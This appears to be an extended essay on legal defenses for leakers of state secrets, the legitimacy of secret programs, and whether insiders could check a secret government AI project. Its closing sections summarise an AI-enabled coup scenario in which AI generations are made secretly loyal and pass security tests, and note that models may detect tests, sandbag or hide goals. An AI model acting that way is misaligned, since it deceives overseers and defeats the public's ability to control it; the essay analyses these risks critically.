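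The defense would work in four steps:

1. The defendant shows that she could reasonably believe she was exposing a substantial violation of law, or "systemic error, incompetence, or malfeasance." Sincerity alone is not enough.
2. She shows that she took reasonable steps to limit the harm, for example by removing names, waiting until the danger had passed or choosing a careful news organization.
3. She shows that she used a channel likely to inform the public.
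4. The government can then defeat the defense only with clear and convincing evidence of specific, imminent and substantial harm that outweighs the expected benefit.

The government could not count harm that came from the wrongdoing itself, such as foreign anger at the torture of prisoners. Otherwise, the worse the government's conduct, the weaker the defense would be. Exposing a named person to danger would count for a lot, and general embarrassment for little.

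Benkler would also have courts presume that some disclosures serve the public interest, including those that reveal grave human-rights violations, manipulation of public opinion about going to war, secret rules that threaten life or liberty, and surveillance programs. If Congress passed a law in response to a disclosure, courts would have to accept that the source's belief was reasonable. If members only introduced bills, the government would have to prove that the information should have stayed secret. This last rule is too generous, because a single sympathetic legislator can introduce a bill. The source also cannot know, when she discloses the secret, how Congress will respond.

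Benkler checked the defense against 22 cases since the Second World War. Ellsberg and Thomas Tamm, who helped expose the warrantless wiretapping, would have qualified. Morison would not have, because photographs of a Soviet ship revealed no American wrongdoing. Morton Seligman would not have either, because his disclosure could have ended the Navy's access to Japanese codes.

The case of Jeffrey Sterling is harder than Benkler allows. A jury later convicted Sterling, a former CIA officer, of telling James Risen about an operation to feed Iran flawed nuclear designs. Benkler calls the operation successful and says the disclosure revealed no failure, but Risen's book presented the operation as a reckless blunder that might have helped Iran. A jury hearing the defense would have had to decide which account was right, using evidence that the CIA considered among its most sensitive.

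### Why Boot rejects a right to disclose

Many lawyers base a defense on the source's freedom of speech. Boot has three objections. He thinks a legal right to disclose properly classified secrets would be a legal right to break the law, which makes no sense. He also points out that courts that recognize such a right immediately weigh the public benefit of a disclosure against its harm, while an ordinary right to speak does not require showing each time that the benefit is greater. Finally, he argues that people want to protect sources because the public needs the information, not because officials have a deep personal interest in revealing it.

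His first objection is the weakest, because a legislature can write an exception into its own prohibition, and a source who stays within the exception breaks no law. The other two are persuasive. Ellsberg's disclosure mattered because of what Americans learned from it about the war, and it would have mattered just as much if he had found no fulfillment in making it.

Boot prefers a justification defense, in which the defendant admits doing something the law normally forbids but argues that it was right in the circumstances, as in self-defense. Someone who pleads an excuse, such as mental illness, instead concedes that the act was wrong but denies responsibility for it. Under Boot's proposal, the defense fails unless the source first shows that she revealed grave wrongdoing, which can include hiding a major policy from public debate. If she shows this but was careless or ignored a workable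 lawful channel, the court can still reduce her sentence.

That flexibility would have suited Manning's case, because a court could have given her credit for the video and the casualty records from Iraq while still punishing her for the diplomatic cables. Judges would also not have to fully excuse or fully punish a disclosure that did both good and harm.

### Protection written in advance

A defense at trial cannot protect people from retaliation that happens before a trial or without one. Jesselyn Radack, a Justice Department lawyer, revealed evidence that the government had violated the rights of an American captured with the Taliban. She was never charged, but investigators pursued her and she lost jobs because of pressure on her employers. Benkler concedes that the defense he proposes would not have helped her. A statute can forbid such retaliation and specify in advance what officials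 may reveal.

In 2001, Canada's Parliament tried to spell out when a disclosure should be excused. Its secrets law, now called the Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act, offers a defense to people permanently bound to secrecy, who are mainly intelligence staff. The source must be trying to reveal a crime that she reasonably believes an official has committed, or is about to commit, in the course of government work. She must first have taken her concern to the head of her department or the deputy attorney general, and then to the agency that reviews intelligence work, and received no response from either in a reasonable time. She may skip these steps only to prevent death or serious injury. The judge then weighs the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy.

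These conditions are clear but very narrow. An official reply, even an unconvincing one, seems to rule out the defense. A source who exposes a lawful program that voters would reject has no defense, because she has revealed no crime.

The Tshwane Principles go much further. Legal and human-rights groups drew them up in 2013 as nonbinding guidance for governments. They list kinds of wrongdoing that officials should be free to report, and they would protect a disclosure to the public if lawful channels had failed or were too dangerous to use. The source would have to reveal no more than necessary and reasonably believe that the benefit outweighed the harm. A source whose disclosure fell outside this protection could still raise a public-interest defense in court. Having both is sensible, because no legislature can list every abuse in advance.

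### The European Court of Human Rights

European governments have to follow something closer to Boot's balancing test, although the court that imposes it speaks of free expression. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the court ruled for Iacob Guja, a press officer whom Moldova's chief prosecutor had dismissed for giving a newspaper letters that showed political pressure on prosecutors. The European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) restates the six criteria from that case:

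- whether the source had another channel available;
- the public interest in the information;
- whether the information was authentic;
- the harm to the employer;
- whether the source acted in good faith;
- how severe the penalty was.

Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. He gave a journalist 16 confidential documents, mostly the tax returns of multinational companies, after a colleague had passed on hundreds of files about their tax deals. The Luxembourg courts convicted him and eventually fined him 1,000 euros. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. It found that the documents had made an essential contribution to an existing debate, and that the national courts had considered only the harm to PwC rather than all the effects of the disclosure.

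*Case Law, Strasbourg, Halet v Luxembourg* (Voorhoof, 2023) describes the ruling as refining the six criteria, and two of the refinements matter a great deal for secret programs. First, a source should normally report internally before going outside, unless the internal channel is unreliable, she is likely to face retaliation, or the information concerns the very essence of the employer's activity. The third exception could cover an NSA analyst who objects to mass surveillance, because that is something her agency exists to do. Second, the court held that a source who has carefully checked her information does not lose protection just because it turns out to be wrong.

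A court would probably demand more from an intelligence officer than from Halet, who revealed tax returns rather than military secrets. But the European Court of Human Rights had already applied the criteria to an intelligence officer in *Bucur and Toma v. Romania* (2013). It ruled for the officer, who had used a press conference to reveal illegal telephone tapping and received a suspended prison sentence.

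Verfassungsblog's *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023) argues that the *Halet* judgment still falls short for whistleblowers. One clear weakness is that the court refuses to define a whistleblower in general terms and decides each case on its facts. This gives little reassurance to an official deciding whether to speak, since Halet waited more than ten years after his disclosure to learn that Luxembourg should not have convicted him.

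### The United Kingdom's refusal

In 1985 a London jury acquitted Clive Ponting, a defense official who had sent a member of Parliament documents about the sinking of an Argentine cruiser. The judge had told the jurors, in effect, that the interests of the state were whatever the government said they were. Parliament then replaced the law with the Official Secrets Act 1989, which makes it a crime for current and former members of the intelligence services to disclose anything about their work without permission. Prosecutors do not have to show that the disclosure did any damage.

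David Shayler, a former officer of the domestic intelligence service MI5, was prosecuted under the new law for giving documents to a newspaper in 1997. Britain's highest court ruled in 2002 that he could not argue that he had acted in the public interest. The judges thought the ban on disclosure was compatible with free expression because he could have asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. A jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to six months in prison. Payne Hicks Beach, a London law firm, notes that British law allows public-interest arguments in other disputes over leaked information, including breach-of-confidence cases.

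In 2020 the Law Commission, an independent body that advises on legal reform, recommended a public-interest defense. Dearden reports in *Public interest defence must be created for leakers violating Official Secrets Act* that the commission wanted Parliament to decide which factors a court should consider. The commission also proposed an independent commissioner to hear officials' concerns. The legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg wrote that the commission could not be sure the Official Secrets Act 1989 was compatible with the right to free expression. He also reported that the government had rejected the defense.

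The government has not changed its position since. In a debate on a proposed office for national security whistleblowers, ministers said they had no immediate plans to reform the Act (Parallel Parliament, *National Security Bill Debate*, 2023). On March 9, 2026, the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the government was not considering any change because intelligence staff already had established channels for raising concerns (Parallel Parliament, *National Security*, 2026). Like their American counterparts, these channels would probably offer little to an official who objects to a policy that ministers have approved.

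Supporters of reform point to Britain's allies. PoliticsHome's *Without protections, spy law reform will criminalise journalists and civil servants* says that Australia, Canada and New Zealand have similar defenses and that "the sky has not fallen in there." This is weak evidence of what a generous defense would do, because the rules in Canada and Australia are so restrictive. No defendant is known to have won an acquittal with Canada's defense. In Australia, David McBride, a former military lawyer, gave journalists classified files about alleged unlawful killings by Australian soldiers in Afghanistan. He pleaded guilty after a judge rejected his argument that he had a duty to the public, and in 2024 he received a sentence of more than five years, which an appeals court upheld in 2025.

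| Rule or proposal | What must the disclosure reveal? | Must the source report internally first? | What does she gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benkler | Serious illegality or systemic failure | No | Acquittal or a lighter sentence |
| Boot | Grave wrongdoing, including a major policy hidden from debate | Yes, with exceptions | Acquittal or a lighter sentence |
| Canada | A crime committed in government work | Yes, except to prevent death or serious injury | Acquittal |
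| Tshwane Principles | Listed kinds of wrongdoing, or other matters under the fallback defense | Usually | Protection from retaliation and prosecution |
| European Court of Human Rights | A matter of public interest, even if lawful | Usually | A ruling that the state violated her rights |
| United Kingdom, intelligence staff | Nothing qualifies | She needs official permission | No defense |

### Why sources go to prison and publishers mostly do not

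The Luxembourg court that first convicted Halet and his colleague acquitted the journalist who had used their documents. American prosecutors also usually distinguish between leakers and publishers, although the case against Julian Assange was an exception. The wording of the law only partly explains this, since Section 798 of the Espionage Act expressly covers anyone who "publishes" communications intelligence. But the Supreme Court has been protective of publishers. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), it ruled that a radio host could not be held liable for broadcasting an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in the recording. Prosecutors also know that charging a newspaper would cause an uproar.

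British law protects publishers less, since the 1989 Act also covers people who pass on a secret that an official has disclosed. Still, Parliament has been more willing to help journalists than their sources. A change to the National Security Act gives people a defense if they had a reasonable excuse for receiving a benefit in the form of information. According to Wiggin's *National Security Act government confirms protection for journalists*, the change followed concerns that the law could criminalize reporting.

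The usual moral argument for treating the source and the reporter differently is that the source promised to keep the secret and the reporter did not. The broken promise makes the source's conduct worse in one respect, but the newspaper does more to spread the secret, because it reaches millions of people. The government still has its documents after a leak, so comparing the source to a thief and the newspaper to a handler of stolen goods doesn't work well. The government loses control over who else can read the documents, and most of that loss comes with publication, which the source usually intended and the newspaper carried out.

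If the public's need to know outweighed the source's promise of secrecy, breaking that promise does not justify imprisoning her while the reporter goes free.

A better argument rests on how each kind of prosecution affects public debate. The government chooses and trains its employees and needs some way to hold them to their duties, but it does not choose reporters. If it could imprison reporters too, it could punish people for discussing a secret long after the secret was out, and editors would become cautious about many harmless stories. This is a good reason to protect publishers more than sources, but not a reason for a court to ignore the public benefit when it tries the source. The Knight First Amendment Institute observes that sources receive the harshest punishments while journalists who report the same secrets may win Pulitzer Prizes. A defense based on public benefit would narrow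 that gap only for the most valuable disclosures.

### What a defense would change

The outcome of a case like Snowden's would depend heavily on how the defense is worded. He would probably be acquitted of disclosing the telephone-records program under Benkler's defense, since the program involved surveillance and Congress later voted to end it. He would probably lose under Canada's rules, because he went to journalists before taking his concern to an outside review body. His disclosures about operations in mainland China would be hard to defend under either.

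The Knight First Amendment Institute expects a defense to bring out important secrets sooner, and suggests that an insider might have revealed the telephone-records program in 2003 instead of 2013. Nobody can test that, but a lower risk of prison would plausibly persuade some people to speak. The institute doubts that a flood of disclosures would follow, because a source who misjudged the balance would face the same punishment as now. She would also have to pay for a defense that a jury might reject. And she would have a reason to be careful, since a court would give her credit for removing names and choosing a responsible newspaper.

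Courts would have to decide whether a secret deserved protection, a question on which American judges usually defer to the executive. If they kept deferring, the defense would rarely succeed. Benkler would therefore let both sides use documents that newspapers have already published, even if they are still classified. He would keep hearings open in most cases and normally have judges dismiss the charges if the government refused to release relevant evidence.

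A trial would at least be a better place than most to judge a secret, because the document is already public, both sides can argue about it, and some of the consequences are known. In 1971 the Supreme Court justices had to guess what publishing the Pentagon Papers would do, whereas a jury trying Ellsberg two years later could have looked at what had happened.

Harm that only the government knows about would remain a problem. Suppose a disclosure led a foreign agent to stop sending reports. To prove it, prosecutors would have to tell the judge and the defense lawyers, and perhaps the jury, that the agent existed. Judges can let prosecutors summarize some of the evidence, but a summary may be too vague to meet Benkler's standard of proof. The government would then have to choose between telling more people about the agent and letting a leaker who had done damage go free.

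## Whether a program can be legitimate when its only public check is illegal

Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records because a contractor broke the law. If citizens can find out what their government is doing only through acts that it punishes as crimes, the trouble may go deeper than the wording of the Espionage Act. It may cast doubt on the government's right to run such programs at all. The argument for that doubt has five steps:

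1. Power over people is legitimate only if those who hold it answer to the public.
2. The public cannot hold anyone to account for what it does not know.
3. Lawful overseers see what the executive shows them, and they may not tell the public about it.
4. The public therefore learns of a secret program only through illegal disclosure.
5. So the program's legitimacy depends on people who are willing to break the law.

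Much of this reasoning comes from Sagar's 2007 article *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, published six years before his book. The reasoning applies to any secret program, but each premise needs qualifying.

### Whether power must answer to the public

Wells states the usual view, that democratic governments must be transparent and accountable to claim legitimacy. But an elected government has some legitimacy before it accounts for any particular decision. Sagar accepts that secret decisions by elected officials are minimally legitimate, because the people chose the officials and approved their offices. He worries about how the officials use their power.

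Bellaby argues that intelligence agencies exist to protect the political community, not to serve democracy. On this view, the protection a secret program gives could justify it, even if no one answers to the public for it. But protection can't be the only test, since a competent dictatorship may protect its subjects well. Bellaby also comes close to the democratic view, because he thinks that withholding information wrongs people by preventing them from deciding for themselves how to act toward their own state.

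A government can hide the details of a policy without hiding the policy itself, as it does when it keeps nuclear launch codes secret. The premise is therefore much more convincing for policies than for details.

### What the public has to know

Even Geoffrey Stone, who wanted Snowden punished, accepts the second premise. Stone (2018) writes that citizens must know what their representatives are doing "if they are intelligently to govern ..."

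Secrecy weakens elections because rival candidates cannot criticize a record they cannot see. It also distorts debate about programs the public already knows about, because officials can appeal to evidence they refuse to show. Sagar cites Alberto Gonzales, Bush's attorney general, who said the warrantless wiretapping had been "extremely helpful" but that he could not give examples because the program was classified. Citizens were free to disbelieve him, but Sagar argues that if they disbelieved every such claim, there would be no point in letting the government keep secrets.

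The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson propose a compromise in which a government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding details. For example, the government would have needed public approval to have secret prisons, but would not have had to say where they were. Sagar objects that the executive would still decide whether it was safe to discuss the policy, and could say that even admitting the policy existed would do harm. He points out that the government refused for half a century to reveal even general figures for intelligence spending.

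Aftergood notes that Congress has since overturned those barriers. Sagar's example therefore shows that an executive can resist the compromise for a long time, but that legislators can eventually enforce it. The compromise gives a reasonable reading of the second premise, which is that citizens need to know that a program exists and roughly what it does.

The public might also find out later. Jeremy Bentham thought that most secrets reach a date after which publicity can do no harm, and that the public could judge officials then. He admitted that such a date can hardly be fixed for defense and foreign relations. In practice the executive decides when it has arrived, and Sagar (2009), in *Who Holds the Balance?*, adds that partisanship can undermine the public's judgment even when the information comes out. Shortly before Ronald Reagan's papers were due for release, George W. Bush issued an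 order letting a sitting president withhold the papers of earlier ones. Historians expected Reagan's papers to cover the part Bush's father had played in the Iran-Contra affair. Barack Obama revoked the order in 2009, so presidents do sometimes lift restrictions imposed by their predecessors. But a late judgment cannot undo a war, and by then the officials responsible may be retired or dead.

### What overseers can see and say

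Inspectors general and judges have uncovered serious abuses without help from a leak, so overseers are not always limited to what the executive shows them. In some cases they are, and most members of the Senate intelligence committee, including Ron Wyden, learned of the warrantless wiretapping from the news.

Sagar thinks that even if Congress solved this problem by giving one committee access to everything, citizens would still lack a good reason to trust it. In *Federalist* No. 26, Alexander Hamilton argued that voters could rely on the legislature to guard against a military conspiracy, because at least one member would be sharp enough to notice it and honest enough to warn them. Members of a secret committee are not allowed to give that warning on their own. The committee has to vote on what to release, so a majority can protect a president of its own party or release secrets to embarrass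 one from the other party. Legislators and judges in Germany, Norway and Canada have had more access to secret intelligence than their American counterparts, but wider oversight in Europe did not prevent abuse. A 2006 Council of Europe report found that some member states had knowingly helped the United States detain and move prisoners unlawfully.

Sagar's point about trust goes slightly too far, because when old records come out, citizens can see how a court or committee behaved and extend some trust to its successors. Judge Walton's 2009 orders restraining the NSA are good evidence that the surveillance court could be strict. But the government released them only after Snowden's disclosures, so the public has even this evidence of lawful oversight partly because of a crime.

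### Whether illegal disclosure is the only route

The fourth premise is false as a general claim. Truman announced the atomic bomb, officials plant stories about programs they want to defend, and human-rights groups and foreign courts sometimes uncover what the U.S. government hides. Manosevitz reports Sagar's view that before the United States had permanent intelligence agencies, its secret operations were narrow and brief and soon became public whether or not anyone wanted them to.

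The premise that a program's only public check is illegal is much closer to the truth for long-running programs that the executive wants to hide and the overseers have approved. In those cases, nobody with lawful access has both a reason and permission to tell the public. This was true of the collection of telephone records for years.

### Legitimacy, evidence and deterrence

Even with its premises qualified, the argument does not quite reach its conclusion, because a program could "depend" on illegal disclosure in several ways.

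It is implausible that disclosure itself makes the program legitimate. A source has no authority to give, since nobody elected her, and the Claremont Review of Books quotes Sagar's description of leaks as "a form of usurpation." The telephone-records program did not become legitimate in June 2013 because people had read about it. It would also be strange if two otherwise identical programs differed in legitimacy only because one had an employee who leaked it. If anything can supply the missing authority, it is a later public decision, such as the 2008 vote that gave much of the NSA's wiretapping a legal basis.

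Disclosure might give citizens evidence of whether a program is legitimate without being what makes it legitimate. A secret program could then be perfectly proper even though nobody outside it has grounds for saying so. Delmas would resist this separation, because she thinks that the public's ignorance can itself threaten a government's legitimacy. She is right about major policies. If a government must answer to its citizens, they need some working way to find out what it is doing, but her argument does not require that way to be illegal.

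Finally, the possibility of disclosure can deter abuse even when no employee commits the crime of leaking, as long as one plausibly might. Suppose exposure would harm a self-interested official twenty times as much as an abuse would benefit him. He should refrain once he thinks the chance of exposure is above 5 percent. The legal philosopher David Luban, whom Sagar cites, argues that the best way to get policies that could survive publicity is to make publicity more likely. Sagar considers a substitute, giving officials a lie-detector test on whether they believe citizens would approve, but rejects it because an official who is convinced he is right would always pass.

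That official is also hard to deter with the threat of a leak, since he expects the public to forgive him. Others may respond by hiding their conduct better. Officials destroyed documents during the Iran-Contra affair, and some in the Clinton administration wrote in code to avoid incriminating themselves. An agency can also remove the threat without outsiders noticing, by giving the work only to people it is sure will keep quiet.

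The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that citizens' ability to judge some secret programs, and part of the restraint on officials, depend on people willing to break the law. This does not make every such program illegitimate, but it means that public confidence in these programs depends on disclosures the government is trying to prevent.

### Sagar's case for toleration

Sagar (2013) concludes in *Secrets and Leaks* that the country must tolerate unauthorized disclosures, and at times even celebrate them, because they are the only credible check on the executive. Shafer notes that Sagar still wants them to remain illegal. Sagar also argues that the government should not suppress them altogether even if it could, because they are the main way citizens and lawmakers learn of hidden wrongdoing.

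The legal scholar Alexander Bickel defended a similar arrangement in 1975. He conceded that the contest between government secrecy and the press was "a disorderly situation surely," but thought that putting it in order would sacrifice either privacy or public discourse (quoted in McCraw and Gikow 2013).

Sagar calls his conclusion "bitter medicine," according to Aftergood, because readers can never be sure which disclosures to believe, and rival leaks create intrigue and paranoia. Sagar therefore wants the public to treat disclosures skeptically and to criticize irresponsible journalism. He hopes that competition among journalists will help, as when other reporters exposed Judith Miller's misuse of anonymous sources on Iraq's weapons. That correction came after the invasion, so skepticism protects readers better against later misleading stories than against the first one.

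Sagar opposes legalizing disclosure because one part of the government would then have authority to leak what another part had authority to classify. He calls this a contradiction in the structure of public authority, but it is not obviously one. Judges may already order the release of documents that an agency wants to withhold, and constitutions often let one official overrule another. Canada's secrets law contains an exception for some disclosures, and that exception is coherent, however narrow it is. Sagar has a good practical objection to letting every employee decide what to release, but it doesn't rule out a limited defense in court.

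Toleration is also unfair to sources, because the public gets the information while the person who supplied it may go to prison. Forrester (2013) points out in *When states keep secrets, who decides which ones are worth keeping?* that Sagar's view leaves citizens relying on the virtues and vices of individuals. Sagar himself said in 2007 that officials would need prudence and integrity to act openly. A country that relies on such people has a reason to reduce the risks they face.

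### The view that the state has failed to build proper institutions

On a second view, a state's institutions are shamefully inadequate if it takes crimes to keep the state honest. Delmas wants internal channels that respond well enough to reduce illegal disclosures. Kwoka (2015) argues that improving transparency laws would better protect national security secrets. One plausible reason is that officials have less cause to leak when the public can get important information lawfully. Bellaby similarly proposes an independent body to approve secrecy.

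Sagar named two ways to resolve the problem: improving public oversight, or accepting that private people will have to check public power. He doubted that an independent regulator would help, because whether a particular secret is reasonable is often a political question, and a regulator that answers it in secret may also be serving its own interests. Citizens would still have to trust a body whose work they could not see.

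But he assumes that the regulator would have to work entirely in secret. A legislature could let it disclose the existence and outline of any program after hearing the executive's objections, even without the executive's consent. Its decisions would still be political, but voters could see and criticize many of them, though they could not check its decisions to stay silent. The regulator would also need insiders to tell it about programs the executive had concealed, but those insiders would be acting lawfully.

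This second view is right about where the fault lies, but it is less useful to an official in a country that has not built such a body. Institutions also cannot reasonably be expected to catch everything. An occasional illegal disclosure of something a good system missed does not discredit that system, but a system has failed if citizens routinely learn of major policies that way.

### Consent through elected representatives

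A third answer is that a program's legitimacy does not depend on illegal disclosure, because elected representatives can consent to secrecy on the public's behalf. David Pozen, in an earlier article that Bellaby quotes, reasoned that if the public has voted for a system of secrecy, officials who keep secrets under it are carrying out a popular mandate.

Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, gives a more elaborate version. If people have a human right to the information they need to make autonomous choices, they will still disagree about what that includes. Some will want to know about electronic surveillance, and others will also want diplomatic cables or the tax records of officeholders. The fair way to settle the disagreement is to give everyone an equal say, which in practice means legislation. A freedom-of-information law therefore determines both what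 people have a right to know and what the state may keep secret.

Mokrosinska finds support in a 2013 judgment against Serbia. Serbia's intelligence agency had refused to give information to a private group, even after the country's information commissioner ordered it to. The European Court of Human Rights treated this defiance of domestic law as a breach of the group's human rights.

Bellaby replies that consent has to be informed. People who approve a general system of secrecy have not agreed to every program that officials later hide inside it. In the Serbian case, the agency ignored the limit that the law had set, and the group could prove this only because it knew enough to make a request. But if an agency oversteps the law in a program that nobody has heard of, citizens cannot know that it has exceeded their consent.

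Consent by representatives is most persuasive when a published statute describes the kind of program, legislators know how the executive interprets the statute, and they have to renew it periodically. Such a program doesn't need a leak to give it authority, but citizens may still need one to discover that the program has exceeded the statute, as happened with the collection of telephone records under the Patriot Act.

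### Locke on acting outside the law

The problem of officials who break the law for the public's benefit is much older than classified information. John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* defends "prerogative," the executive's power to act for the public good without legal authority, or even against the law. For example, an official might pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading, even if the law forbids it. Locke thought this power necessary because legislators cannot foresee every emergency and may be too slow to respond. In his account, the people judge whether its use tends to help or harm them, and may either accept it or limit it by law.

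A source like Ellsberg resembles Locke's executive in some ways. Both break a general rule when they think following it would hurt the public, and both let people decide afterwards whether they were right. T. S. Ellis, the judge in the case against the two lobbyists, took a similar view at a hearing in 2009. Aftergood quotes him as saying that breaking the law to save the country might be acceptable if the person was willing to say, "I did it. Give me the consequences."

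But Locke gives this discretion to someone who already holds executive power in trust for the people. An intelligence analyst holds no such trust and has no say over what the government publishes. Locke also expects the executive to act where the law is silent or the legislature cannot meet in time. An analyst who discloses secrets does so while Congress is sitting and in breach of a statute. She can answer that Congress could not deal with a program most of its members had never heard of, but whether that excuse holds depends on the facts of the case.

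The later judgment also differs. The people judge Locke's executive by the results. An American source first faces prosecutors who work for the government she exposed, and then a court that will not hear her reasons as a defense. If she stays anonymous, she may escape judgment altogether.

Locke thought the reigns of good princes were the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors would cite their conduct as precedent. His warning applies as much to leakers, since an official who wants to wreck secret peace talks can cite Ellsberg.

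Prerogative is in some respects a better description of the secret programs themselves. Bush authorized wiretapping without the court orders that a statute required, on the grounds that it was necessary for the country's safety. But Locke's defense of prerogative assumes that people can see what the executive has done, and they cannot acquiesce in a program they don't know about. When rulers abuse their power and no earthly judge can decide the matter, Locke lets the people "appeal to heaven," meaning resist by force. He argues that this would not cause constant disorder, because people would resist only once the majority felt the harm. Since most people never feel secret surveillance, someone has to tell them about it, but Locke does not say who may do so.

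## Whether insiders could act as a check on a secret government AI project

If most people never notice a secret program's effects, the public can learn about it only through someone who knows of it. Very few people might know of a secret AI project, meaning a government-run or government-directed effort to build the most advanced AI whose existence, capabilities or rules are classified. Officials have already discussed building one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a congressional commission that in 2024 urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work.

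### A president who already knows

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the pessimistic case in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guesses that AI companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to stay silent longer while they use the system to automate their own research, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competition and a shutdown. A few dozen people would then judge whether the newest systems were safe, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

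That group would decide questions that most citizens would want a say in. Kokotajlo's examples include whether an AI should ever lie for the greater good, whom it should obey if the company and the government disagree, and whether to pay for a slower, weaker system whose thoughts people could monitor.

He also explains why the president would probably not help an insider who objected:

1. If the project's leaders keep the president in the dark, an insider might tell him, and he might shut the project down.
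2. The leaders therefore brief him early and ask for his help in keeping the technology from China.
3. The president is now part of the secret. When an insider speaks out, his first thought is "Traitor!"
4. The White House can then help to prevent further disclosures, or to suppress and discredit them.

This argument is persuasive for a warning addressed to the president, but a public disclosure is also addressed to Congress and the voters. Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records even though two presidents had approved it. Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could stop the project without the president. But he also notes that officials hid the Manhattan Project from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding, which suggests that Congress could have stopped it. The better objection to relying on Congress is that it took two years to act on Snowden's disclosures,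 and it might not have that long to act on an AI project. A president might also listen to some insiders, and he would have every reason to care if one told him that executives were building an AI loyal to themselves.

### Replacing the staff with AI

AI could reduce the number of insiders below a few dozen. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Even dictators have needed soldiers, civil servants and engineers, any of whom might refuse an order or tell someone about it. AI systems that did the same jobs could be loyal to one person. For example, a project could then develop weapons without employing anyone who might object.

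Their most worrying sequence needs only one human participant:

1. The head of an AI project replaces his senior staff with AI systems that follow his instructions.
2. He orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him.
3. That generation builds the same loyalty into the one after it.
4. The armed forces adopt systems descended from these. The systems pass their security tests and later help him to take power.

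The plan the authors described in April 2025 requires AI far more capable than the systems of that time, and it requires the armed forces to give AI jobs that people now do. The authors also expect pressure against it, since many people will want government AI to follow the law and not only the government's leader.

Partial automation would still weaken insiders as a check, because fewer people would understand the project. Suppose each person who understands a project has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. If 500 people understand it, the chance that at least one exposes it that year is over 99 percent. With 50 people the chance is about 40 percent, and with five about 5 percent. The 1 percent figure is invented. It is about forty times the higher of the two rates from the exposure model described earlier, so the real chances could be much lower.

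On the other hand, each remaining employee might know far more than most Manhattan Project workers did. A researcher who supervises hundreds of AI systems would probably see a large part of the project, so the number of people able to expose it might fall less than the number of employees does.

### Knowing, understanding, being believed and being in time

An insider's disclosure works as a check only if enough people know about the project, at least one of them understands what she is seeing and decides to speak, the public believes her, and she speaks before the important decisions are irreversible. If each condition had a 70 percent chance of holding given the earlier ones, all four would hold about 24 percent of the time.

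Evidence from a secret AI project may be harder to interpret than evidence in earlier cases. Anyone who read the Pentagon Papers could see that officials had misled the country, but researchers disagree about how hard it is to keep a highly capable AI under control. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a model may recognize when it is being tested and deliberately perform badly or hide its goals. Kokotajlo compares the problem to rocketry, where rockets still blow up even though engineers understand the physics and have detailed simulations. An employee who sees an alarming test result may not be able to tell whether it is a sign of disaster or a fault that another team has already fixed.

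An insider can make a stronger case when she reports what people did. She can know that managers skipped a required test, or told a congressional committee that a model had passed a test it failed, without knowing how dangerous the model is. Others could check her claim, as they could check that of the supply officer who corrected false testimony.

Documents would help an insider be believed, as they helped Snowden after earlier NSA critics had made little impression. But the government could reply that it had since fixed the problem and that the proof was classified. Few reporters could judge a technical dispute about how a model behaves, and the people best able to judge it might all work for the project.

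Timing is the most serious difficulty. *The New York Times* held the wiretapping story for longer than Kokotajlo thinks companies now keep a capability to themselves. Some decisions about AI might be impossible to undo, such as running a system that escapes human control or giving the armed forces a system with a hidden loyalty. To prevent such a decision, a source might have to reveal the project before anyone had done anything wrong.

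The early disclosures that would be most useful are therefore among the hardest to justify. Sagar would condemn an official who exposed a lawful project that had abused nobody. Delmas would be more sympathetic, because a government building such a system in secret is surely hiding a policy that citizens ought to debate. Her view fits this case better, since by the time an abuse occurred, nobody might be able to correct it. But her view justifies revealing only that the project exists and how the government controls it.

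### What classification would change for AI researchers

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the U.S. government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. An employee who reveals a company's technical secrets can be fired or sued, and is occasionally prosecuted for stealing trade secrets. But no law stopped these employees from telling the public they were worried about their own industry.

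If the same people worked on a classified project, they could probably still sign a letter that contained no secrets, though they might have to submit it for government review first. They could not lawfully explain what they had seen that worried them. If their employment on the project was itself secret, readers wouldn't know why their opinion deserved attention. Strict compartments would also make it hard for employees to find out how many colleagues agreed with them.

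Resignation would also be much less effective. An AI researcher who leaves one company can describe her reasons in general terms and join a competitor with better practices. If the government had brought the most advanced work into a single project, she would have no competitor to join and would still be bound to secrecy after leaving.

The letter is still evidence that AI researchers are unusually willing to speak up. A secret project that hired from the same companies would bring in some of these researchers unless it screened them out, and that screening could also remove many of the people most concerned about safety.

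### Whom AI whistleblower laws protect

Legislators have begun to protect AI employees who report danger, but mainly with private companies in mind.

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | Who may receive the report | Does it reach classified work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier AI developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues | Barely; its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful federal activity |
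| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 | Employees and contractors of AI companies | Regulators, Congress and supervisors | It contains no exemption from the secrecy laws |
| Federal contractor law, permanent since 2016 | Employees of federal contractors | Congress, inspectors general and certain other officials | Not for work done for an intelligence agency |
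| European Union whistleblower directive, as applied to the EU's AI Act | Workers who report breaches of the AI Act | Employers and authorities, and the public in limited cases | No; national secrecy laws still apply, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for national security |

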